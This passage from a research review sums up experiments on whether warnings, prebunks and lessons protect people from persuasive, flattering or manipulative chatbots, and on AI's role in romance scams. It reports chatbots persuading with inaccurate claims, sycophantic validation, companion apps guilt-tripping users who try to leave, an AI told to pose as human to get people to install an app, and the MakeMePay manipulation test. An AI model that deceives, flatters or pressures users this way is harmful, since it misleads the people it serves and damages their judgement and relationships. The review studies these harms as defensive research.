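The prebunks reduced belief in the rumours straight away, and the reduction lasted when 4,385 participants answered again after the election. Articles did about as well as chatbots. Only 10% of participants got an article, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but a large one is unlikely.

Two details favour the view that prebunking does more than breed suspicion. Participants also became less confident in rumours that their own prebunk hadn't covered, which is the umbrella protection that the case for carry-over needs, though only between rumours about the same election. And their trust in the election rose at first, where general cynicism would have lowered it. (The rise in trust had largely disappeared after the election, when voters' trust depends heavily on who won.)

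In both experiments the chatbot did the teaching, and people then had to resist an article. Nearly all prebunking research also tests people on static posts, headlines and texts, with the chatbot experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues a rare exception. Rejecting a written attack on annual check-ups gives people no practice in disagreeing with a friendly assistant that rephrases its point, concedes a little and asks how they are feeling.

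### Help that doesn't become skill

People might also learn from an AI that corrects their mistakes as they make them. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month. In each session, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or AI-generated, then discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer using evidence from a web search. Afterwards, they judged new items alone.

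Participants' accuracy rose by 21% on average with the chatbot's help. Their accuracy on new items they judged alone afterwards was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start, mainly because they got worse at spotting fakes. Their accuracy on items they judged alone before talking to the chatbot didn't change significantly over the month.

Rani and colleagues suspect that people came to depend on the chatbot, but the sample is small and each unaided test had only four new items. All the participants used the chatbot, so boredom or tiredness by the end of a session might explain some of the decline. The finding that a month of corrections produced no detectable learning is better supported than the finding that it made people's unaided judgement worse.

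The chatbot in this study told people the answer and gave reasons for it, whereas Forty made them produce their own arguments. That difference may matter more than whether the lesson is a conversation. To test this, researchers would need to give one group answers and another group practice in arguing, then have both groups spend a month unsupervised with a consistently pleasant AI that is sometimes wrong.

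## Whether warnings help against a chatbot that argues a case

Researchers who study political persuasion have tested chatbots directly, which most prebunking researchers have not. They tell a chatbot to argue for a position and measure how far people's views move. In a few of these experiments, they first warned or taught people about AI persuasion. None of them used anti-phishing training, so they test only whether knowing about AI persuasion helps.

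### How far a chatbot can move people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. Almost 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political position out of 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models that argued for it, and rated it again. On average, the conversation raised their agreement by 9.4 points compared with people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would raise agreement by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. Conversations changed people's ratings 41 to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people kept 36 to 42% of the change.

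Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran similar conversations before three national elections. They compared people whose chatbot supported a candidate with people whose chatbot supported the opponent. The first group was more likely to say they would vote for that candidate, by 2 to 3 percentage points in the United States and 6 to 10 points in Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Knowing this didn't make them immune, but because everyone knew, the experiments can't show how much further unsuspecting voters would have moved.

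Newer models are more persuasive than experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people discuss British policy by text without telling them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The AI shifted their views by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for random members of the public, 6.9 for professional fundraisers and 8.3 for elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. Most of the AI's effect faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later.

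AI can also change what people do. In another experiment by the same team, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a professional fundraiser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that AI increased the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But they found no evidence that the AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. This is a problem for research on warnings, which mostly measures attitudes, because a warning that halves the change in someone's opinion may not halve the change in what they do.

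### Facts, personal details and feelings

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the chatbots one of eight sets of instructions. Chatbots told only to be as persuasive as they could moved people 8.3 points, while those told to focus on facts and evidence moved them 10.6. Two approaches based on rapport and values did significantly worse than the simple instruction. One was deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and asks about the other person's experiences. The other was moral reframing, which presents the argument in terms of the listener's own values.

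Much of the AI's advantage over human experts seems to come from how quickly it can supply information. In the 2026 experiments, the AI normally made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and typing speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had extra coaching. Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot supporting the Canadian candidate Pierre Poilievre increased the share of people who would vote for him by 7.2 points when it could use facts, and by 2.5 when it had to avoid them. For the other candidate, Mark Carney, avoiding facts made no significant difference.

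Many of the claims were false. In the 2025 experiments, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate when the researchers told it to focus on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. People didn't seem to notice inaccuracy. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. So a warning probably works by making people discount everything the chatbot writes rather than by helping them reject the false claims.

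Personalisation added little. In the 2025 experiments, giving the chatbots information about the user increased their effect by an average of 0.43 points. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a 2025 paper based on 900 people, reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive when it had personal details about its opponent. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) retracted that claim in *Author Correction* after finding that a calculation error had produced a p-value of 0.04 instead of 0.07. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

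These results come from arguments about politics, where there are plenty of facts to cite, so they are weak evidence that emotional persuasion is a minor problem. Someone deciding whether to forgive a partner has few statistics to consider. A chatbot can also be warm while supplying facts. In the charity experiment, people rated the AI as both more empathetic and better at arguing than the fundraisers.

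### A warning before the conversation

Orchinik and Rand tested a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning said that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information". It also said that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either factual or emotional appeals. The outcome combined four opinions with a choice between two charities for a $100 donation. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political topics, such as background checks for gun buyers or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. One group of these people also learned which side the AI would take. Every conversation had at least three exchanges, and the AI argued against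 the person's initial view unless that view was near the middle of the scale.

| Warning | Reduction in attitude change, in points out of 100 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Housing: general warning** | 1.8 | 0.7 to 2.9 |
| **Fifteen topics: general warning** | 3.2 | −0.04 to 6.5 |
| **Fifteen topics: general warning plus the AI's side** | 3.5 | 0.1 to 6.9 |

Across both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). When they pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.1 points, although 48% of the 8.4 points that people moved on average without a warning would be about four. The two estimates probably differ because people moved much further on some topics than on others, and the housing experiment, where the reduction was 1.8 points, counts heavily in the combined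 percentage. "About half" is a fair summary of the effect, but the change being reduced was often small.

Some of the 8.4 points may not be due to persuasion. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one when asked again, and the AI was usually pushing them towards moderation. The comparison between warned and unwarned people still holds, because this tendency would affect both groups in the same way.

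Revealing the AI's side made no significant difference (p = 0.86). The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the result agrees with Wood and Quinn's finding that a warning works about as well whether or not it names the position. Participants could probably work out the AI's side from its first reply anyway.

The warning didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, which fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, with a confidence interval from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7. This suggests that people became more guarded in the conversation without coming to distrust AI in general.

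### Emotional appeals

The emotional half of the housing experiment comes closest to testing whether a warning helps people resist an AI that appeals to their feelings. The 1.8-point reduction is an average across the factual and emotional chatbots. Orchinik and Rand compared 32 estimates of the warning's effect, including one for each type of chatbot in the housing experiment, and found no more variation than chance would produce (p = 0.97), so there is no sign that the warning worked less well against emotional appeals.

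That is weaker support than it may seem. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the housing experiment could detect a difference in the warning's effect between the factual and emotional chatbots only if it exceeded two points, which is more than the warning's average effect. If the warning had prevented 2.6 points of change with the factual chatbot and only one point with the emotional one, the experiment would probably have found no difference.

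The warning is less likely to have failed completely against emotional appeals. To produce the same average, it would need to have prevented about 3.6 points of change with the factual chatbot, and a gap that large would be surprising when the 32 estimates varied so little.

The chatbot's emotional appeal was meant to make people feel strongly about a housing policy, not about the chatbot itself. The experiment therefore gives some reason to expect a warning to help against an AI that plays on people's emotions for a cause, but it is much weaker evidence about an AI that someone has come to like and confide in.

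### Learning how models are trained

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a lesson instead of a warning. Participants spent about 15 minutes on LLMimic, a game in which they play a language model being trained. They predict the next word in a text, imitate example answers, and choose between two replies to earn a reward. The game also includes examples of manipulation and shows how models use emotional appeals and personal details. A comparison group watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI.

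Each of the 274 participants then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for donations to Save the Children, and another recommended hotels but prioritized certain ones. The third used MakeMePay, an OpenAI scenario for testing manipulation, in which the AI tries to get money from people by any means and for no particular cause.

People who had played LLMimic had 42% lower odds of being persuaded (95% confidence interval 1% to 66%, p = 0.045). In the comparison group, 32.4% of those who talked to the MakeMePay chatbot agreed to pay. If the average effect applied to that chatbot, LLMimic would reduce that share to about 22%.

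The evidence is weak, though. The overall result is barely statistically significant, and each scenario had only about 45 people per group, too few to show whether LLMimic helped against any particular chatbot. The participants also knew they wouldn't lose real money, which makes it easier to say yes and may make a refusal less meaningful.

It is also unclear why LLMimic worked. Players scored higher on a questionnaire about AI literacy, but people with higher scores were no harder to persuade (p = 0.72). Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, so a loss of trust doesn't explain the result either. Perhaps the examples of manipulation acted as a warning and the lessons about how AI models are trained contributed little. Researchers could check this by testing the game without those examples.

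### Labels that only identify the author

Merely labelling a message as AI-written seems to give people little protection. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author.

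The messages increased support for the policies by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed that increase by only 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), although 94.6% of those who saw the label believed it.

Some studies find that labels matter, but they often measure only what people think of the message. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research review, describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they believed an AI had written them. In another, people who learned that their advice came from an AI thought the source less competent but were just as willing to use the advice.

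Labels may fail because they don't give people a reason to be suspicious. Gallegos and colleagues even described the AI as an expert, which could have made the message more credible. Orchinik and Rand warned people of a possible motive behind the chatbot's arguments, an approach that follows from the persuasion knowledge model.

However, the two studies differ in other ways that could explain the results. People in the label experiment read a short factual message and had no conversation with the AI. Gallegos and colleagues also think labels might have more effect if the AI wrote in a more personal, human-sounding style, as emotionally persuasive AI usually does.

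### When the chatbot is right

Warnings can also stop people from accepting good arguments. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who each held a belief that mainstream economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, which was instructed not to deceive them, tried to persuade them of the economists' view in a three-round conversation.

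Without a warning, the conversation reduced people's agreement with the misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Another group first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data was biased against their political party, along with facts implying that the head of OpenAI supported the other side. Their agreement fell by only 0.86 points, 28% less. Among people who had held the misconception strongly, 34% of those who weren't warned gave it up completely, compared with 22% of those who were.

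DiGiuseppe and Robison also tested a milder notice saying that AI can be biased despite its makers' efforts and that people should not treat it as a definitive source. People who saw this notice moved significantly further towards the economists' view than those who saw a partisan warning. This fits the idea that suspicion of a motive matters more than a general reminder that AI makes mistakes, although a warning about political opponents may also provoke party loyalty. The strongest partisan warning also slightly reduced trust in AI, whereas Orchinik and Rand's did not reduce it significantly.

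So far, there is more evidence that warnings increase resistance than that they improve discernment. Orchinik and Rand used political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides and no right answers, so their experiments could not show whether people's judgement improved. In the LLMimic study, players were also less likely than the comparison group to agree to the charity's request, though that difference was too uncertain to rely on by itself. Players who agreed to pay promised more to the charity than the comparison group ($72 against $63) and less to the MakeMePay chatbot ($43 against $61). This could indicate discernment, but the averages come from very few people.

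### Three exchanges with an opponent

Participants talked to the chatbot soon after the warning or lesson, so these experiments didn't test whether people would remember it a week later. The results are therefore better evidence about notices shown at the start of a conversation than about courses taken months earlier.

The warnings also told people exactly what to be suspicious of, so their success doesn't show that someone who has only taken a phishing course would apply its lessons to a chatbot.

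The conversations were also short. They lasted nine minutes on average in the 2025 experiments, and warned participants in the other studies could finish after a few exchanges. Feelings of closeness to an AI grow mainly through repeated contact, as Akbulut and colleagues found over five days. A warning that works when the AI is a stranger may be less effective after many pleasant conversations with it.

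The chatbot usually disagreed with the participant. DiGiuseppe and Robison compared transcripts and found that people who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, so they hadn't stopped paying attention. This supports Wood and Quinn's explanation that people use a warning to come up with objections.

Arguing back also seems to matter when people haven't been warned. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) describes transcripts from an experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some who resisted thought the chatbot was gullible or naive, and one complained that it saw "everything as sunshine and rainbows".

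A chatbot that tells people they were right all along gives them much less to object to.

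## Whether warnings help against a chatbot that flatters and comforts

A warning can reduce the influence of flattery only if flattery has some influence. Researchers disagree about how much it has, largely because they compare flattering chatbots with different things.

### How much flattery changes people's judgement

The best-known evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, who published three experiments with 2,405 participants in *Science* in March 2026. In one, described earlier, participants had a live conversation about a real quarrel. In the other two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas based on Reddit posts whose writers other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the writer's behaviour.

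| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

(The figures are differences between the flattering and the critical reply, in points on a seven-point scale.)

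Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

A warm, informal reply influenced people no more than a neutral one, so the endorsement seems to matter more than the tone. People trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. This was an early sign that trusting the source less might not protect people.

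All three experiments compared flattery with criticism, so the gap between the two groups could come from flattery making people surer of themselves, criticism making them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, explaining that people often took neutral replies as approval.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a flattering AI with a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without taking sides and had any validating language removed from its replies in a second step. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with the flattering AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. In a separate three-week study, people who talked to a flattering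 AI felt surer of their views than people whose AI challenged them, but not significantly surer than people whose AI was neutral.

These results suggest that much of the gap in the *Science* experiments came from the criticism. Flattery would still be harmful, because someone who takes a quarrel to a flattering assistant instead of a blunt friend misses the criticism and ends up less willing to apologise.

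Conlon and Schwardmann made the same objection to the *Science* experiments and compared AI advice with no AI. Even one-sided advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together. It also made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer, by 0.12 standard deviations. Choices converged more when the AI mentioned more facts and more opposing arguments, which suggests that even a biased adviser tells people things they hadn't considered. An assistant advising on a quarrel can do less of this because it has only one side of the story.

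Two other experiments found no link between sycophancy and changes of opinion. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. In tests where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to be objective was accurate 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the most sycophantic version 9%. Yet people changed their opinions at similar rates whichever version they talked to. The objective version was more likely than the ordinary one to reduce people's confidence in their opinions, which again suggests that disagreement has more effect than agreement. With only about 50 people per version, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

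*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied 616 people in the UK, most of whom had a spoken conversation with GPT-4o about feminism. Sycophancy was related to how people experienced the conversation but not to whether they changed their minds. However, nearly all the conversations were sycophantic, so there were few non-sycophantic ones for comparison.

The evidence that flattery makes people surer of themselves, compared with a neutral conversation, is therefore weaker than the *Science* results suggest, and much weaker than the evidence that people like flattery.

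### Three weeks of feeling understood

The three-week study is the longest experiment on flattery described here. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Participants assigned an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm.

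At the end of the study, people in the flattering group were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those in the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they didn't spend less time with others. They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family.

Feeling understood may explain the drop in satisfaction. People in the neutral group felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 in the flattering group. The narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction, although this kind of analysis can't establish causation. People may find their friends less satisfying when an AI seems to understand them just as well with less explaining.

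A difference of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers had classed satisfaction as an exploratory measure. The AI did not remember earlier conversations, as many commercial assistants do, so those assistants might have a larger effect. Nobody in the study received a warning. If flattery harms people by making them feel understood, a warning would have to change that feeling, because a user could recognize the flattery and still come to find their friends disappointing.

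### Three banners above a flattering chatbot

The warning-label experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues is the most direct test of whether awareness helps against flattery. It had 2,610 participants, each of whom discussed a real conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o that treated their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Each person sent eight messages. One group saw no banner, and the other three saw one of these above the chat throughout:

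- **Basic:** the chatbot is AI and not human.
- **Sycophancy:** it is AI, and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- **Impact:** the sycophancy warning, plus a sentence explaining that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The basic banner had no detectable effect. The other two made people trust the AI less, think it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But neither made people feel significantly less understood, validated or cared for. Neither reliably changed how much people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

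This is the gap between trust and influence that people who doubt carry-over would expect. However, the experiment doesn't quite establish that the banners failed. Before running it, the researchers chose 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth caring about, and planned to conclude that a banner had failed only if the 95% confidence interval excluded a benefit that large. These are the results for the two explicit banners:

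| Outcome | Banner | Improvement, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling less in the right | Sycophancy | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 |
| Feeling less in the right | Impact | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 |
| More willing to repair | Sycophancy | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.17 |
| More willing to repair | Impact | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.09 |

Only the last result meets that standard. The other three are consistent with no benefit, but also with a small one.

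Everyone in the experiment talked to a flattering AI, so the results can't show how much of flattery's influence the banners removed. Comparing them with the live experiment in *Science*, which used a very similar set-up, gives a rough idea. The first column of figures below is an estimate from the published confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Flattering AI compared with critical AI | Change with the two explicit banners | Share of the effect removed |
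|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +0.28 | −0.18, −0.16 | About 60% |
| Trust in its ability | +0.30 | −0.11, −0.11 | About 35% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.31 | −0.15, −0.11 | 35 to 50% |
| Feeling in the right | +0.63 | −0.08, −0.09 | About 13% |
| Willingness to repair | −0.26 | +0.06, −0.01 | None to 25% |

(Effects are in standard deviations.)

On these figures, the banners removed a third or more of flattery's effect on trust, but only about an eighth of its effect on people's sense of being right. The warnings about political chatbots roughly halved attitude change. If the banners had worked as well, people's sense of being right would have fallen by about 0.3 standard deviations, and the confidence intervals rule out a drop that large.

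But the first column includes the effects of both criticism and flattery. If flattery accounts for only half of the 0.63, a banner that halved flattery's influence would produce a change of about 0.16, which the experiment can't rule out. Telling whether the banners did much worse than the political warnings would therefore require a comparison with a neutral AI, which neither experiment included.

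### Other warnings and lessons

In *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, Marvel and Ju (2026) tested warnings in political discussions. Ibrahim and colleagues report that labels in this study did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident. This result is important because warnings about an opposing chatbot had worked in politics.

A lesson might also help by teaching people how to get less flattering answers. Chatbots tend to be less sycophantic when a user asks a question than when the user states a belief, so someone who knows this can avoid some of the flattery. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tried this approach with 60 people who had little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items by usefulness in a survival scenario, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then gave a final one.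 They did this twice before the lesson and twice after.

All participants watched a video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing clear prompts. The other learned to leave their own assumptions out of prompts and to ask for criticism and evidence.

The second lesson changed the AI's answers. The odds that the AI repeated a user's mistake at the same place in the ranking were 74% lower than in the group that got general tips (95% confidence interval 27% to 91%). But the AI was just as likely to include the mistaken item somewhere in its advice, and people's final rankings were no more accurate. The researchers suggest that some of this repetition comes from a model's tendency to reuse whatever is already in the conversation, rather than from flattery.

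The study was small, and both groups had heard about sycophancy, so it can't show whether awareness is better than ignorance. It does show that the advice can be difficult to follow in practice. A user can ask about survival equipment without including their own guess, but it is hard to describe a quarrel without taking a side.

Knowing more about AI doesn't necessarily make people rely on it less either. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people to decide whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for a flood barrier. An AI then argued against the experts. In every version of the experiment, most people who had approved the budget changed their decision after the conversation. People who rated their own AI literacy highly trusted the assistant's competence less but relied on it more. They may have overestimated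 their knowledge, and the researchers didn't teach them anything, so the study is weak evidence about what a good course could do.

### Why a warning helps against an opponent but not a flatterer

Ibrahim and colleagues offer several reasons why their banners had so little effect, including the third-person effect and the feeling of being understood. The contrast with politics suggests other reasons.

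Orchinik and Rand's chatbot usually argued against the participant. A warning makes people discount such arguments and stay close to their original opinion, which counts as resistance. A flattering AI mostly tells people what they already think, so discounting its praise also leaves them close to their original opinion. In a quarrel, that opinion may be the problem. The warning removes some false support for it but doesn't give them the other person's side.

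People also have less reason to suspect an AI that agrees with them. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues on subjects such as gun control and abortion. People saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and ones that disagreed with them as biased. In the *Science* experiments, flattery had more influence on people who thought their adviser was objective. A warning could help by making the AI seem less objective, but the banners reduced its perceived objectivity by only 0.11 standard deviations, perhaps too little to make a difference.

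Marvel and Ju's result supports this explanation, because their warnings failed when the AI agreed with people on political subjects. If politics were easier to warn people about, those warnings should have worked.

Orchinik and Rand measured opinions before and after the conversation, so they could see how far each person moved. The banner experiment measured people's sense of being right only afterwards. People start with very different views of their own quarrels, which makes a small effect harder to detect. The two outcomes also differ in how much they matter to people. Admitting that you treated your sister badly is more painful than changing your mind about housing policy, so people may resist it whatever they think of the chatbot.

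Measurement probably isn't the whole explanation. The banner experiment could detect changes in trust as small as 0.11 standard deviations, and the banners' effects on people's sense of being right were smaller than that.

**Feeling understood.** The explicit banners did not make people feel less understood, as we would expect if warmth works through emotion. But other evidence suggests that feeling understood does more to bring people back than to change their minds. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three AIs and choose one, 54.6% chose the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Frantzi and colleagues also found that sycophancy affected people's experience of a conversation but not their opinions.

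Yazan and colleagues tested warmth more directly. Some participants had an assistant that praised their questions and used friendly emojis, while others had one that explained the flood barrier through their job or hobbies. Either feature alone made the assistant less persuasive than a plain one, and an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Greetings and emojis convey only limited warmth, and the assistant disagreed with experts instead of comforting anyone. Still, these results and the finding in *Science* that a warm tone made no difference make it unlikely that friendliness alone changes people's judgement. An endorsement might change it by making people feel understood, but no experiment here has separated the effect of being endorsed from the effect of feeling understood.

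If a flattering AI makes people only slightly surer than a neutral one does, even a perfect warning would change very little. This probably explains part of why warnings fail, and it makes their failure less alarming. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Ibrahim and colleagues' flattering AI reduced people's satisfaction with other people. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje's more sycophantic chatbots also sometimes shifted political attitudes, even though standard models had no effect.

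Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned possible motives, whereas the banners described what the AI might do but not why anyone would want it to. A banner might work better if it explained that companies tune their models on users' ratings, and that users rate agreement highly. This would be easy to test.

The direction of influence seems the most important of these differences, because it explains why warnings failed against sycophancy even in political discussions. It also helps explain why there was so little influence for warnings to reduce, since an AI that agrees with people can't change their views as much as one that disagrees. But no experiment has varied both the direction of influence and the warning in the same study.

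### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could randomly assign people to an AI that agrees with them, disagrees with them or stays neutral, with or without a warning, and have each person discuss both a policy and a quarrel of their own. They would measure opinions before and after, along with trust and feeling understood. Each explanation predicts a different result:

| If this explains the contrast | The experiment should show |
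|---|---|
| Direction of influence | The warning works against the disagreeing AI and fails against the agreeing one, on both subjects |
| Outcome measured | The warning works on the policy and fails on the quarrel, whichever way the AI leans |
| Feeling understood | The warning fails wherever people feel understood, even by an AI that disagrees with them |
| Small effects | Without a warning, the agreeing AI has almost the same effect as the neutral one |

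The experiment would have to be large. Suppose flattery makes people 0.3 standard deviations surer than a neutral AI does, and a warning halves this effect. If each person is measured once, the experiment would need about 1,400 people in each of its four groups, or 5,600 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction. Measuring opinions before the conversation as well would reduce the number needed.

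Another group could get the warning and a question, such as how the other person would describe the quarrel. If flattery harms people mainly by leaving out criticism, the question should help more than the warning, because it prompts them to consider the other person's side themselves.

### When the user tries to leave

Companion apps, which offer users an AI friend or partner, can go beyond flattery and pressure users to stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers exchanged a few messages with chatbots on six apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, and then wrote something like "I think I'll log off now." They collected 1,200 replies, 200 from each app, and sorted the manipulative ones by tactic. Some hinted at a reward for staying. Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, demanded an answer to a question, ignored the goodbye, or were written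 as though the user needed the chatbot's permission to leave.

This pressure has more in common with a phishing email than flattery does. A hint that the user will miss something resembles a deadline, and the user can respond with one clear act, closing the app. The chatbot is also pushing against the user's decision to leave. If warnings failed against flattery because it doesn't push against what the user wants, they should work better here, and a phishing course might even help a little.

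No one seems to have tested whether warnings help people resist a chatbot that flatters and comforts them. The researchers had no attachment to the chatbots and wrote the goodbyes themselves after only four exchanges. A user who has confided in the same companion for months may see the manipulation just as clearly but stay because leaving feels unkind.

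## Whether awareness helps when the relationship is the scam

Anti-phishing training has its best chance of helping against romance-baiting, because the friend or lover is invented and the relationship leads to a fake investment. A companion app, by contrast, may pressure people to stay but doesn't pretend to be a person.

Victims lost more than $5.8 billion to relationship scams in 2024, according to FBI figures cited in *Anansi* (2026), a study of job scams that arrive by message. By July 2025, the FBI had referred 64 victims for suicide intervention. Many researchers call these scams "pig butchering", but *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) avoids the term because it dehumanises the victims.

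### The warning signs at each stage

Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into three stages:

- **Hook.** A stranger makes contact, often through a dating profile or a text that seems meant for someone else. After some friendly questions, they suggest moving to a private messaging app.
- **Line.** For weeks or months, the stranger writes often, takes an interest in the victim's life and seems to share their values. They appear to be well off, and gradually offer to teach the victim how to invest.
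- **Sinker.** The victim puts money into a site or app that shows impressive gains. Early withdrawals may work. Then comes pressure to invest more, and later withdrawals run into fees, frozen accounts or "system errors" until the victim runs out of money or gives up.

The phishing checklist has little to catch until the last stage:

| Checklist item | Hook | Line | Sinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sender** | Unknown, like anyone on a dating site | A familiar name by now | A trusted friend |
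| **Link** | Usually none | Usually none | The investment site or app |
| **Urgency** | None | None | Strong, mostly after the first payment |
| **Authority** | None | Apparent success with money | The friend's expertise and the profits on screen |
| **Verify** | Little to check yet | Only through the scammer | Early withdrawals make the site look genuine |

Verification, the most useful defense in an office, is much harder when the relationship itself is the scam. A clerk can call the real finance director to check a request, but there is no real person to call when a friend is invented. Even a video call proves little, because scammers use face-swapping software or a stand-in. A cautious victim might invest a small sum and try to withdraw it, but scammers often allow the withdrawal.

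Training could still help at the start, even if the person doesn't recognise the scam. Former scam workers told Gressel and colleagues that they dropped people who rarely replied or kept expressing doubts, because building a friendship took so much labour. A wary answer to a stranger's text might therefore be enough to make a scammer give up. AI could weaken this protection by reducing the labour needed to keep talking to doubters. Some people also welcome the contact. *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, a study of known fraud victims, notes that loneliness and money worries, which a course can't do much about, make people more receptive to messages that promise relief.

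### A week with an AI friend

Gressel and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia. Most of the insiders were low-level scammers, and most of those were trafficking survivors whom syndicates had forced to do the work. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% worked on the hook and line stages, which are mainly scripted text conversations.

All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said ChatGPT was part of daily work. Operators used it to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies, so clumsy language is no longer a reliable warning sign. None described an AI running a whole friendship on its own. Forced labour was still cheaper, and senior staff took over to ask for money.

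The researchers ran a seven-day experiment to find out whether an AI could build the friendship alone. Participants thought they were getting to know two people over WhatsApp, and spent at least 15 minutes a day talking to each. One partner was a person from the researchers' university with six hours of training. The other was an AI, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, told to pass as human. Both partners kept the friendship platonic and followed similar plans for building trust. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

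Of the 22 people who finished, 46% installed the AI's app and 18% installed the human's. They also trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007).

Ten people installed the AI's app and four installed the human's. With so few people, the 95% confidence intervals for those percentages are roughly 27% to 65% for the AI and 7% to 39% for the human. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but an exact test for paired answers finds this (p = 0.03) only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. If one of them installed only the human's, p rises to 0.07.

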